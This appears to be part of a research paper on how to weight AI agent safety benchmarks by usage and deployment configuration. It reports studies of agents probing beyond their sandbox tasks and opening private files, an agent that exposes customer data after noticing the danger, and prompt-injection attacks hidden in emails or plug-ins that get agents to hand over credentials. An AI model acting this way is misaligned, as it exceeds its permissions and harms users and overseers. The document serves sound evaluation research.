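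The same data show that a benchmark weighted by usage could give frontier models very little weight. Claude Fable 5.2 processed 0.75 trillion tokens in its first week in the ranking. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 58 trillion, 77 times as many. Fable's share would probably grow after its first week, but it would have to grow many times over to affect the average much.

Much of the use of closed models does not go through OpenRouter, because customers buy directly from the developer. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's own model interfaces, up from 16 billion in Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and 10 billion the quarter before. That is about 222 trillion a week. OpenRouter's ten most used models together processed 138 trillion in the November week, and Google's most used model on OpenRouter had handled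 just 2.4 trillion a week in mid-September. Google's figure combines all of its models and does not separate agents from simple text processing, so it cannot be used to weight individual models.

### Downloads and company spending

Downloads capture some of the private use that OpenRouter misses. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models, mainly through Hugging Face downloads. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million cumulative downloads by March 2026. Meta's Llama had 476 million, and DeepSeek had reached 128 million in January. But DeepSeek ranked first of the three on OpenRouter, where its models processed 14.4 trillion tokens in the year that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, compared with 5.6 trillion for Qwen and 4.0 trillion for Llama.

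Size explains most of this reversal. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen has 44% of the downloads in that range. DeepSeek has 47% of the downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters. Few people can run models that large on their own machines, so customers tend to rent DeepSeek's through services like OpenRouter, while Qwen's small models run on private computers where nobody counts the tokens.

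Downloads are also a crude measure of private use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. A software company whose automated tests fetch a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year without doing any real work with it. Another company might download a large model once, serve it to millions of customers and add only one download. Cloud providers often keep their own copies. Cumulative downloads never fall, so they favour old models. Llama was still second by cumulative downloads in March 2026, though it had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten open-weight models by August 2025.

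Lambert and Brand argue that the various measures are strongly correlated and show the same trends. The measures do agree on their main finding, the shift from American to Chinese open-weight models, but not closely enough to set a benchmark's weights. A panel weighted by downloads would consist largely of small Qwen models, while one weighted by OpenRouter tokens would give more weight to large DeepSeek models.

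Surveys of companies give a third picture, in which closed models dominate. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 495 US decision-makers and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21% (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Open-weight models had 11%, and Chinese open-weight models 1%. Tunguz, an investor who analyses OpenRouter's traffic, likewise describes open models as a fraction of overall use.

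A survey by another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, instead put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending among 100 very large companies (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). Both firms disclose that they have invested in the company they found to be ahead, Menlo in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. The choice of respondents may also explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues surveyed only large companies and left out AI coding start-ups, which are heavy users of Anthropic's models. The respondents were not a random sample, and Wang and colleagues say that the survey may over-represent companies that are advanced in their use of AI.

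Spending on models is a poor measure of how much agents are used. Tully and colleagues found that only 16% of deployments at large companies and 27% at start-ups were true agents, in which a model plans, acts and adapts to the results. Most of the rest followed a fixed sequence of steps around a single call to a model. If developers differ in how much of their revenue comes from agents, their shares of spending will be the wrong weights for an agent benchmark.

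### A cohort of agents chosen by use

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, chose which agents to study based on how much their models are used. They borrowed the design of long-running medical studies such as the Nurses' Health Study, which followed more than 100,000 nurses to learn how habits like smoking affect later disease. They treated each agent as a member of the cohort and its model as analogous to a person's genes. Many agents can share a model, but each keeps its own notebook of past work and builds up its own history.

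The safety study included 200 agents based on nine models from five developers. Every agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order, for a total of 3,600 task runs. Each agent had a command line, a tool for running code and a notebook that carried over between tasks. The instructions listed the files each task required and said that the others were not part of it, but did not forbid the agent to open them.

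Jiang and Colditz recorded two kinds of behaviour. "Curiosity" meant opening an unneeded file inside the task folder. "Probing" meant going further, such as looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine's settings, attempting something the environment blocked or using private information found along the way. They used fixed rules to score every command in the logs. The results for probing matched a separate language model's on 98.4% of tasks and a human reviewer's on all 50 tasks in a random check.

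Agents opened a file they didn't need, which counted as curiosity, in 23% of tasks, and they probed in 18%. An agent that had opened such a file had about twice the odds of then probing in the same task (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would prevent about a quarter of the probing, if curiosity causes probing. Curiosity fell with experience, from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the remaining twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%.

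A companion study of 106 agents on the same nine models found wrong or missing answers in 30% of 2,120 tasks. When two agents with the same model attempted the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. A benchmark that runs each model once per task would miss this variation.

The pooled probing rate of 18% depends directly on how many agents ran on each model. The odds ratio for curiosity should not depend much on this, because the analysis adjusts for the model. If nᵢ agents ran on model i and probed at rate fᵢ, the pooled rate is Σᵢ (nᵢ/200) fᵢ, so each model is weighted by its share of the agents. The weights matter more when agents differ widely, as they did here. Of the 200 agents, 128 never probed, while the other 72 probed in about half of their tasks. If every agent had been equally likely to probe, independently from task to task, at most about 3% would have finished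 all 18 tasks without probing. If much of this difference comes from the models, running more agents on one developer's models could change the 18% substantially.

Jiang and Colditz allocated agents to developers "approximately according to their estimated shares of deployed use", then added more model sizes to reflect differences in capability. Because the shares apply to developers rather than to individual models, a developer's little-used model may count as much as its most popular one.

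The shares come from two sources, Menlo's report and OpenRouter's shares of text requests for the week of 19 October 2026. Menlo's figures describe November 2025, almost a year earlier. Menlo asked US companies how their AI workloads were divided among models, weighted the answers by each company's scale and called the result spending. OpenRouter counts requests from developers worldwide, so the two sources do not sample the same population.

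The size of the disagreement is easy to work out from OpenRouter's figures for two weeks later. Anthropic has 40% in Menlo's report and 5.8% on OpenRouter, OpenAI 27% and 19.3%, and Google 21% and 13.6%. Everyone else goes from 12% to 61.3%. Switching from the first source to the second therefore moves 49 percentage points of weight between developers. In general, if two sets of weights differ by moving a share d, the pooled rates can differ by at most

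d × (highest fᵢ − lowest fᵢ).

Among the phone agents that Tang and colleagues tested, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 7.9% to 41.5%. With that spread, the change of source could move the pooled rate by as much as 17 points. The effect would usually be smaller, because the weight would rarely shift entirely between the agents with the highest and lowest rates.

The 18% is best read as the rate at which this mix of nine models probed on these 18 tasks in this sandbox. Jiang and Colditz write that their findings show what the design can estimate, "not how deployed agents behave". The study still improves on the usual convenience panel because they state where their weights came from. They also plan to release the complete logs, which would let anyone recalculate the rate with different shares.

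### The cost of unequal weights

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss with the design effect, the factor by which the variance of an estimate exceeds that of an equally large sample without weights. Suppose an evaluator divides n runs equally among k models, and single runs have the same variance σ² for every model. Each model then gets n/k runs, so the variance of R is

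Σᵢ uᵢ² × σ²/(n/k) = (σ²/n) × k Σᵢ uᵢ²

and the design effect is k Σᵢ uᵢ². With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 this is 3 × (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 3 × 0.46 = 1.38. An evaluator who makes 3,000 runs learns as much about R as from about 2,170 unweighted ones. The loss grows as use becomes more concentrated. For the ten leading models in OpenRouter's November ranking, weighted by tokens, the design effect is about 2.3, so that 10,000 runs are worth roughly 4,400.

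Dividing the runs in proportion to use avoids this loss of precision. The three models would get 1,800, 900 and 300 runs, and the design effect would be 1. But the least used model would have 300 runs instead of 1,000, which nearly doubles the standard error of its failure rate. The allocation would also suit only the shares it was based on. Equal allocation gives a less precise average for any one set of shares than an allocation matched to them, but it measures the two less used models more precisely, which is useful if the shares are likely to change.

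Kish's formula covers only the effect of the weights. Testing the same agent repeatedly can reduce the effective sample size much more. In Jiang and Colditz's cohort, 36% of agents did all of the probing, in an average of 49.5% of their tasks, so the variance between agents' individual rates must be at least 0.36 × 0.495² − 0.178², or about 0.056. If the 200 agents were a simple random sample, the standard error of the pooled rate would be at least 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for 3,600 independent tasks. The 3,600 tasks would be equivalent to no more than about 520 independent ones. Neither calculation includes the uncertainty in the usage shares, which is probably the larger problem for agents.

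### Changing shares, exposure and rare dangers

Usage shares go out of date quickly. Between 9 and 15 September 2026, weekly traffic for Tencent's Hy4 preview fell from 19.7 to 13.6 trillion tokens in OpenRouter's ranking, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna overtook it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from outside the top ten to fifth place. Only two of the ten models from 15 September were still in the top ten in the November ranking. Those two had 20% of the top ten's tokens, so a benchmark that had tested all ten September models would have had no results for the models that processed the other 80%.

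Company spending also shifts, though more slowly. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put Anthropic's share at 32% in July 2025, and the firm's December estimate was 40%.

Evaluators can publish each model's failure rate separately and date the usage weights, so that anyone can update the weights without rerunning the benchmark. This doesn't help with models that nobody has tested. But developers' shares are steadier than those of their models. The seven developers with models in the September top ten account for 87% of the tokens in the November top ten. An evaluator could therefore use the results for a developer's latest tested model until its successor has been tested, which would be a reason to sample developers, as Jiang and Colditz did. This assumes that successive models from one developer fail at similar rates, which evaluators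 can check with benchmarks that test a model alongside its predecessor, as OpenAgentSafety does.

More fundamentally, popularity does not measure exposure to harm. In the OpenRouter study, roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's. A model used for roleplay usually has no access to files it could delete. Weighting by all tokens would therefore have given DeepSeek a large weight in an agent benchmark, mostly for use that did not involve agents. Counting only requests in which the model used a tool would help, and OpenRouter logs that information.

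Agents' mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If sᵢ is the average harm from one of model i's failures, the expected harm per run is Σᵢ uᵢ fᵢ sᵢ. For example, one model might do 90% of runs, mostly drafting documents, while another does 10%, mostly on companies' live databases. If both fail 5% of the time, but a failure costs $10 in the first case and $1,000 in the second, the less-used model causes about 92% of the expected harm. I think this shows that a usage-weighted failure rate doesn't measure total damage. It can still measure how often agents fail, provided that the runs counted are really agents' runs.

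Averages can also hide a small number of very dangerous uses. A model with 0.1% of runs and a failure rate of 80% adds only 0.08 percentage points to R, but if agents made a billion runs a year, it would produce 800,000 unsafe ones. An attacker may well choose such a model because it refuses so little, and may run it privately, where its use appears in no ranking. OpenRouter also leaves out requests that customers keep private. The model's recorded share could therefore be far below its true share, and for the gravest harms even the true share would be a bad guide to how much testing the model needs.

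## Treating the deployment configuration as the unit

A model's share of use does not show what people let it do. One company gives an agent read-only access to a few documents, while another lets an agent built on the same model delete them. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 against the same attacks in three harnesses. The attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot.

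None of these figures is GLM-5.2's failure rate in general. Write f_mc for the failure rate of model m in configuration c, and v_mc for the share of the model's runs that take place in that configuration. The model's overall failure rate is

f_m = Σ_c v_mc f_mc

which depends on how people deploy the model as well as on the model itself. If 90% of GLM-5.2's runs took place in OpenClaw and 10% in Nanobot, its rate under these attacks would be 50.5%. With the shares reversed it would be 16.8%. In the words of *Boiling the Frog* (2026), another agent benchmark, "safety is a property of the model operating through a particular harness".

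A usage-weighted average therefore contains a second set of weights, which its makers may never have chosen. Written out in full, it is

R = Σ_m u_m Σ_c v_mc f_mc

so the weight of each configuration is u_m v_mc, its share of all agent runs.

### What differs between deployments

Two agents that use the same model can differ in their harness, tools, permissions, standing instructions, human oversight and memory. For example, one agent may start each run without any memory of earlier work, while the other keeps notes from it.

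Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, changed several of these parts one at a time in a simulated bank. Four open-weight models, small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, each handled 156 customer cases under a forty-section rule manual. In one kind of case, a customer asks to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day limit has passed. The simulated bank carried out every action the agent chose, even forbidden ones.

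With a plain loop of tool calls and the manual in its instructions, the agent broke a rule in 9.6% of cases. Adding eighty harmless entries of customer history raised the rate to 11.1%. Replacing the manual with a search tool raised it to 11.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a second copy of the same model to review every action and message lowered the rate to 6.4% without increasing wrongful refusals. But agents got 66.7% of cases involving the 14-day limit right with or without the reviewer. Huyut suggests that the reviewer made the same mistakes with dates as the agent.

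Standing instructions can affect what a model does even when it has noticed the danger. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five coding harnesses. The instructions in one harness, OpenAI's Codex, tell the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to let anyone download a company's support files without logging in. The model wrote in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data, and it considered pausing. It then went ahead, citing the instruction to work autonomously and a setting that prevented it from asking for approval. In another run with the same model, harness and instructions, it stopped.

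Feng and colleagues chose to turn off the approval steps in Codex and the permission checks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and they warn that their results do not describe stricter settings. The choice is understandable, since an automated benchmark has nobody to approve actions, but it means that the benchmark covers only deployments that run without human approval.

### When the safest model depends on the harness

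If some harnesses were simply safer than others for every model, a benchmark could use just one and still rank the models correctly. To see when this works, split the failure rate of model m in harness h into four parts:

f_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and β_h is the corresponding difference for the harness. The interaction, γ_mh, is whatever the first three terms leave unexplained about this pair of model and harness. If every γ_mh is zero, the gap between two models is the same in every harness.

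In Bai and colleagues' results, which of two open-weight models looks safer depends on the harness. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more often than attacks on MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw, by 23.5 percentage points, but less often in Nanobot, by 14.2 points.

An interaction between a model and its harness can come from a mundane detail of the software. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 difficult command-line tasks. In the OpenHands harness, Claude solved 36 and GPT solved 31. In a sparser harness called Pi, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Pi puts no time limit on commands by default, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. GPT set its own limits on most commands and needed less help from the harness. These scores measure ability, but a missing safeguard could plausibly affect models unequally too, because some models check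 their own actions and others rely on the harness to do it.

Feng and colleagues found a large interaction between model and harness in safety. They paired each of 212 hazardous coding tasks with a harmless twin, and scored an agent only on tasks whose twins it completed in all four attempts. GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and on 77.0% in Codex. It completed 96.2% of the twins in both, so a difference in ability cannot explain the gap. Among the nine models that ran in both harnesses, GLM-5.3 ranked second safest in Mini-SWE-agent and seventh in Codex.

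The push to keep going in Codex's instructions may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it. GLM-5.3 did harm on 45.5% of tasks in Pi, which has no such instructions, and the other ten models differed by only 6 to 15 points between their best and worst harnesses. (All these rates are higher than failure rates per run, because one harmful attempt out of four was enough to count against the agent.)

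Not every study finds an interaction. One of Huyut's four models ranked first with the reviewer (93.6% of cases handled correctly) and last with the search tool (82.1%), but another barely changed. A test for interaction gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive at best. Huyut also cites *SABER* (2026), a set of 716 coding tasks on which harmful violations were nearly as common in one agent framework as in the two others tested.

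### Two studies that seem to disagree

The largest experiment on whether the harness matters appears to show that it hardly does. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models questions from four safety benchmarks, scored 60,112 answers, and preregistered the hypotheses and main tests. The benchmarks test for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, agreeing with a user's opinions to please them, and refusing requests that only look dangerous. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model could reason and use simple tools before answering. In "multi-agent", a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it. In "map-reduce", the model split the question into smaller ones, answered these separately and combined the results.

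Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic were within two percentage points of direct answering, the margin Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of this loss may come from how map-reduce handled the test. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the calls that answered the smaller questions almost never received the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of the five models tested regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 regained nothing. Someone who deploys map-reduce would still get the worse answers, but those answers are weak evidence that the scaffold weakened the models' safety training.

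One reason ReAct made so little difference is that the model usually didn't use the tools it provided, which were a calculator, a notepad and a search over the text of the question. The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, and only 24% of the ReAct records that logged tool use contain one. In the rest, the model answered in a single call, much as it did without a scaffold.

Bai and colleagues compared complete agent products instead. Each of their 128 cases combines an ordinary request from the agent's owner with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent handles, such as a setup guide, a plug-in, an email or a stored note. The agent works through three messages from its owner in a sandbox with simulated services. Four models ran in all three harnesses, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran only in OpenClaw. Every case ran three times, giving 384 runs per configuration.

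GPT-5.4 judged from the record of each run whether the attack had succeeded. Its verdicts matched those of fixed rules in 89.7% of a sample of 360 runs. The judge's errors are too few to produce GLM-5.2's 42-point gap in attack success between OpenClaw and Nanobot. Inability to complete tasks doesn't explain the gap either, because GLM-5.2 completed its owner's task in 95.3% of runs in OpenClaw and 92.9% in Nanobot. It may partly explain why DeepSeek V4-Pro was attacked successfully less often in Nanobot, where it completed 80.0% of tasks, compared with 94.5% in OpenClaw.

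Bai and colleagues think the harnesses differ in how clearly they show the model where an instruction came from and who authorised it. In one case, GLM-5.2 handed over newly issued credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. Comparing whole harnesses cannot establish which of their many differences changed the model's behaviour.

| | Gringras | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
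| What varies | Ways of organising calls to a model | Complete agent products |
| Task | Answer a question | Do a job that contains an attack |
| Unsafe outcome | A wrong, biased or flattering answer, or a misjudged refusal | The attacker's aim is achieved |
| Largest gap between harnesses, averaged over models | 7.3 points | 22.2 points |
| Largest gap for one model on one benchmark | 47.5 points | 42.1 points |

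The two headline results are also hard to compare because "one in 14" is an average over six models and four benchmarks, whereas "over four times" describes the model that changed most. The studies look much less opposed when the same kind of figure is compared, as in the last two rows. Gringras's largest gap comes from DeepSeek V3.2 on the misconceptions benchmark. Compared with answering directly, the model scored 9.7 points higher with the critic and 37.8 points lower under map-reduce. The missing answer options probably explain at least part of that drop.

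Gringras's averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce cut Claude Opus 4.6's rate of independent answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%, but the average over models moved by only 0.4 points. Across all four benchmarks, Llama 4 was the least safe of the five models with complete data when they answered directly, and the second safest under map-reduce. Gringras concludes, as do Bai and colleagues, that each configuration needs its own test.

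The choice of scaffold can explain a small share of the variance in safety outcomes and still make a difference that any user would care about. Gringras reports that it explains 0.5% of the variance, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This is variance between single answers, each either safe or unsafe. When about 73.7% of answers are safe, it equals 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The variance between the four scaffolds' average rates is about 0.00086, which is 0.4% of that and close to the published figure. The same calculation gives 3.4% for the four models that Bai and colleagues ran in every harness, even though moving from OpenClaw to Nanobot cut the average attack rate from 55% to 33%.

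### How people deploy agents

These experiments show that configurations matter, but not which ones are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on that. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single action by an agent, from customer traffic on its public API. Claude then classified each call based on its context.

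About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

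The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figure could also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample includes some security tests, which Anthropic could not reliably separate from real work, and it covers only one company's models.

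Oversight also changes as people get used to an agent. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

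The configuration can therefore change while the model, the harness and the tools stay the same. Suppose that people who approve each action catch half of the unsafe ones, and that others catch none. An agent that fails in 10% of runs when left alone would then fail in 6% if 20% of sessions ran without approval, and in 7% if 40% did. None of these studies measured the share of unsafe actions that people catch, and the experienced users' interruptions would reduce the difference between the two failure rates.

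### Calls, tasks and size-biased sampling

Anthropic points out that its sample over-represents deployments that make many tool calls. This is size-biased sampling, in which a unit's chance of entering the sample grows with its size. A survey of train passengers over-represents crowded trains for the same reason.

Suppose that agents carry out equally many coding tasks and email tasks, and that a coding task takes 50 calls and an email task 2. A thousand tasks of each kind produce 50,000 coding calls and 2,000 email calls, so coding makes up 50/52, or 96%, of the calls in a random sample. In general, if p_j is the share of tasks of kind j and k_j the average number of calls per task, the share of sampled calls is

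p_j k_j / Σ_i p_i k_i

If 2% of the coding tasks and 10% of the email tasks fail, the true failure rate per task is 6%. Weighting the two rates by their shares of calls gives 2.3%.

Dividing each kind's share of calls by k_j and rescaling corrects the bias, as it does for shares of tokens. With the same invented task lengths, a field with half of all calls would have only about 4% of tasks. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of calls in Anthropic's data, but its real share of tasks is unknown because Anthropic cannot reliably link its customers' separate calls into sessions and so cannot calculate k_j.

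The bias probably also affects the other percentages. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex ones. If complex tasks take more calls, as seems likely, the share of tasks with a person involved is higher than the share of calls. Irreversible actions also look rarer when counted by call than by task. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 50 calls would include at least one such action 33% of the time. These actions must cluster in certain kinds of work, so the 33% only illustrates how different the two counts can be.

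Sampling calls is still the right way to measure some things, such as the share of agents' actions that cannot be undone, but estimating a failure rate per run requires a sample of runs. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. A session is much closer to a run than a call is, but the study covers only one product and gives more weight to people who start many sessions.

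### Too many configurations to test

One objection is that nobody could test all the configurations in use. Ten models, ten harnesses, four sets of tools, three permission levels, and memory and approval each on or off already make 4,800 combinations. At 384 runs each, as in HarnessRisk, testing them would take about 1.8 million runs. Harnesses also change with every update, and companies write their own instructions.

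An evaluator who wants the average across configurations needs only a sample. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and on how much the configurations differ, and hardly at all on how many exist. The twelve attack rates for the models that Bai and colleagues ran in every harness have a standard deviation of about 22 points. If deployed configurations varied by that much, a simple random sample of 200 would estimate their average with a standard error of 22/√200, or 1.6 points, whether there were 4,800 configurations or several million. Measurement error would add somewhat to this. Drawing the sample at random is harder, because nobody has a list of deployed configurations.

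A few features may also explain most of the variation. If the effects of a configuration's parts simply add, then 26 numbers (one overall average and 25 differences from it) describe all 4,800 combinations. Allowing each harness's effect to differ by model adds 81 more. An evaluator could estimate these numbers from a modest set of well-chosen configurations and predict the results for the rest.

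Across the same twelve attack rates, differences between models account for 66% of the variance, differences between harnesses for 19%, and interactions, together with a little noise, for the remaining 16%. Adding a model effect and a harness effect therefore captures about 84% of the variance. The resulting predictions still have a root-mean-square error of about 8 points, and the largest error, 14 points, is for DeepSeek V4-Pro in Hermes. They also wrongly rank MiniMax M3 as the safest model in Nanobot.

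Studies of ability have similar findings. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks and found that the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) likewise reports that the base model mattered most for performance. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) used a statistical model that splits an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold. Its estimates for the models correlated at 0.974 with those from a single fixed scaffold. This correlation is weaker evidence for the split than it looks, because models ran in only three scaffolds on average, which left little chance for the split to fail.

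To find out which features matter, researchers have to change them one at a time, as Huyut did with the reviewer. Wang and colleagues built a harness for this purpose that lets them switch off planning, summaries of old steps or direct access to tools while leaving the rest unchanged. Safety researchers have done less of this for permissions and human approval, which vary widely in practice, according to Anthropic's data.

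More tasks are no substitute for more harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks, all of them tests of ability, using a measure of how reliably a benchmark ranks what it tests, from 0 to 1. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the underlying models, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. With unlimited tasks on a single benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models can rise no higher than

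σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n)

where σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold, and n the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.75 with three and 0.9 with nine. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

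In the twelve HarnessRisk results, the interaction variance appears to be about 0.4 times the variance between models. That would put the ceiling near 0.71 for one harness and 0.88 for three, although four models are too few for a firm estimate. An evaluator with a fixed number of runs would then often do better to spread them over several harnesses than to write more tasks for one. A company that has already chosen its model and harness can test that configuration directly.

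## Lists of deployed agents and what they leave out

To draw a random sample of deployed configurations, an evaluator needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the population to sample from. Nobody keeps such a list for deployed agents. Researchers have compiled lists of agent products, public code and projects where agents work, mostly for other purposes, and each covers a different part of the population. An evaluator who treats one of these lists as the whole population may get precise estimates that don't apply to the agents it leaves out.

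### How researchers build lists

The simplest way to list agents is to search by keyword on GitHub, where programmers publish code. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) collected 1,575 code repositories whose name or description contained "agent" together with "AI", "LLM" or "assistant". Anyone can repeat such a search, but it misses agents that their makers call "copilots" instead, and all agents whose code is private.

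Another method is to look for traces of agents at work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 GitHub repositories for two files in which projects give coding agents standing instructions, and analysed the instructions of 5,998 projects. The repositories were all those with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), recent changes and one of thirteen main programming languages. *Agentic Much?* (2026) also searches for configuration files. Some coding agents also sign the changes they make, but others don't, so signatures reveal only part of their work. All these traces identify places where agents work rather than the agents themselves, since one project may use three agents and thousands of projects may use the same one.

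Researchers also start from existing lists. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026) assembled 139 repositories of agents for scientific research. Two such lists supplied 83, searches that branched out from known repositories supplied 30, and most of the rest came from papers and a leaderboard. None came from an undirected search of GitHub alone, so an agent that nobody had written about was unlikely to be included.

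### Missing, ineligible, duplicate and changed entries

Undercoverage, where a list lacks some members of the population, often comes from a popularity threshold. *Agentic Much?* notes that even a minimum of 10 stars excludes the vast majority of GitHub's repositories. Such thresholds are reasonable because GitHub is full of templates and abandoned experiments. But they also exclude agents that have no stars and can still do damage, such as one that somebody wrote in a weekend and connected to a company's email.

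Lists also contain ineligible entries. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) searched GitHub for "AI agents" and found 82 popular, active repositories. It dropped 35 because their code was not in Python, and manual checks removed 7 of the remaining 47 as not being agent software. When two people first labelled the repositories independently, their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So it can be hard to tell whether an entry belongs on the list at all. (Dropping the 35 did not remove ineligible entries. An agent written in JavaScript is still an agent, so this step added undercoverage.)

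Duplicate entries often arise when an agent changes its name. OpenClaw, for example, was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. An agent with two entries is twice as likely to be selected. Suppose that 60 agents appear on a list once and fail in 2% of runs, while 20 appear twice and fail in 8%. The average failure rate over the 80 agents is 3.5%, but a random draw from the 100 entries would on average give 4.4%. An evaluator who notices the duplicates can correct for this by dividing each drawn entry's weight by the number of entries its agent has.

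Whether two entries are duplicates depends on the unit being counted. *Agentic Much?* leaves out forks, which are copies of a repository that someone else can develop separately, so that they don't dominate the sample. That makes sense in a study of projects, but if the unit is a deployment configuration, two companies that run the same code with different permissions count separately.

Entries also change after listing. Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, selected 5,807 repositories from a dataset of projects that had received code from agents by July 2025. They could analyse only 5,435, because owners had renamed, deleted or archived the other 372 (6.4%). A missing repository is easier to notice than a new model behind a product that keeps its name. The product's entry on the list stays the same, although its old failure rate may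 no longer apply.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) compiled the best-documented list of agent products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found 95 candidates by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each in its research mode, questions such as which AI agents were currently the most significant. They compared the candidates with other lists, including a directory of more than 600 agents, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. They then applied three groups of criteria as of 31 December 2025, and 30 agents passed.

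| Criteria | How many an agent must meet | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | All four | Does most of a task with little oversight; pursues a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own; can choose tools and change things on a computer; adapts to new and loosely specified tasks |
| Impact | At least one | 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars; a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer that belongs to certain industry groups or has signed certain safety commitments |
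| Practicality | All three | Open to the public; usable without software engineering skills; general purpose |

Twelve of the 30 agents are chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code. Five work mainly through a web browser or a device's screen, and 13 are platforms on which businesses set up agents for their own work. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources. The selection criteria kept the list short enough to document in this depth, but they are less suited to defining a sampling frame. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller or newer agents may differ from those they chose.

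The public availability requirement excludes agents that companies build for internal use or have not yet released. For example, the OpenAI prototype that took part in the Hugging Face breach could not have qualified, however capable it was.

The general-purpose requirement excludes specialised agents, such as those that only write code or analyse legal documents. Claude Code is included because it can do other work through code, but GitHub Copilot is not included. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample of its own traffic, so agents that only write code may well do a substantial share of all agent work.

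The requirement that an agent work off the shelf excludes frameworks that programmers use to build their own agents. OpenHands, the harness Vijayvargiya and colleagues used to run every model for OpenAgentSafety, was among the 95 candidates but not the final 30. A great many agents may be missing for this reason. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that sampled from 73,014 projects built on ten agent frameworks. Some of these projects are surely toys, but the total is still far larger than 30.

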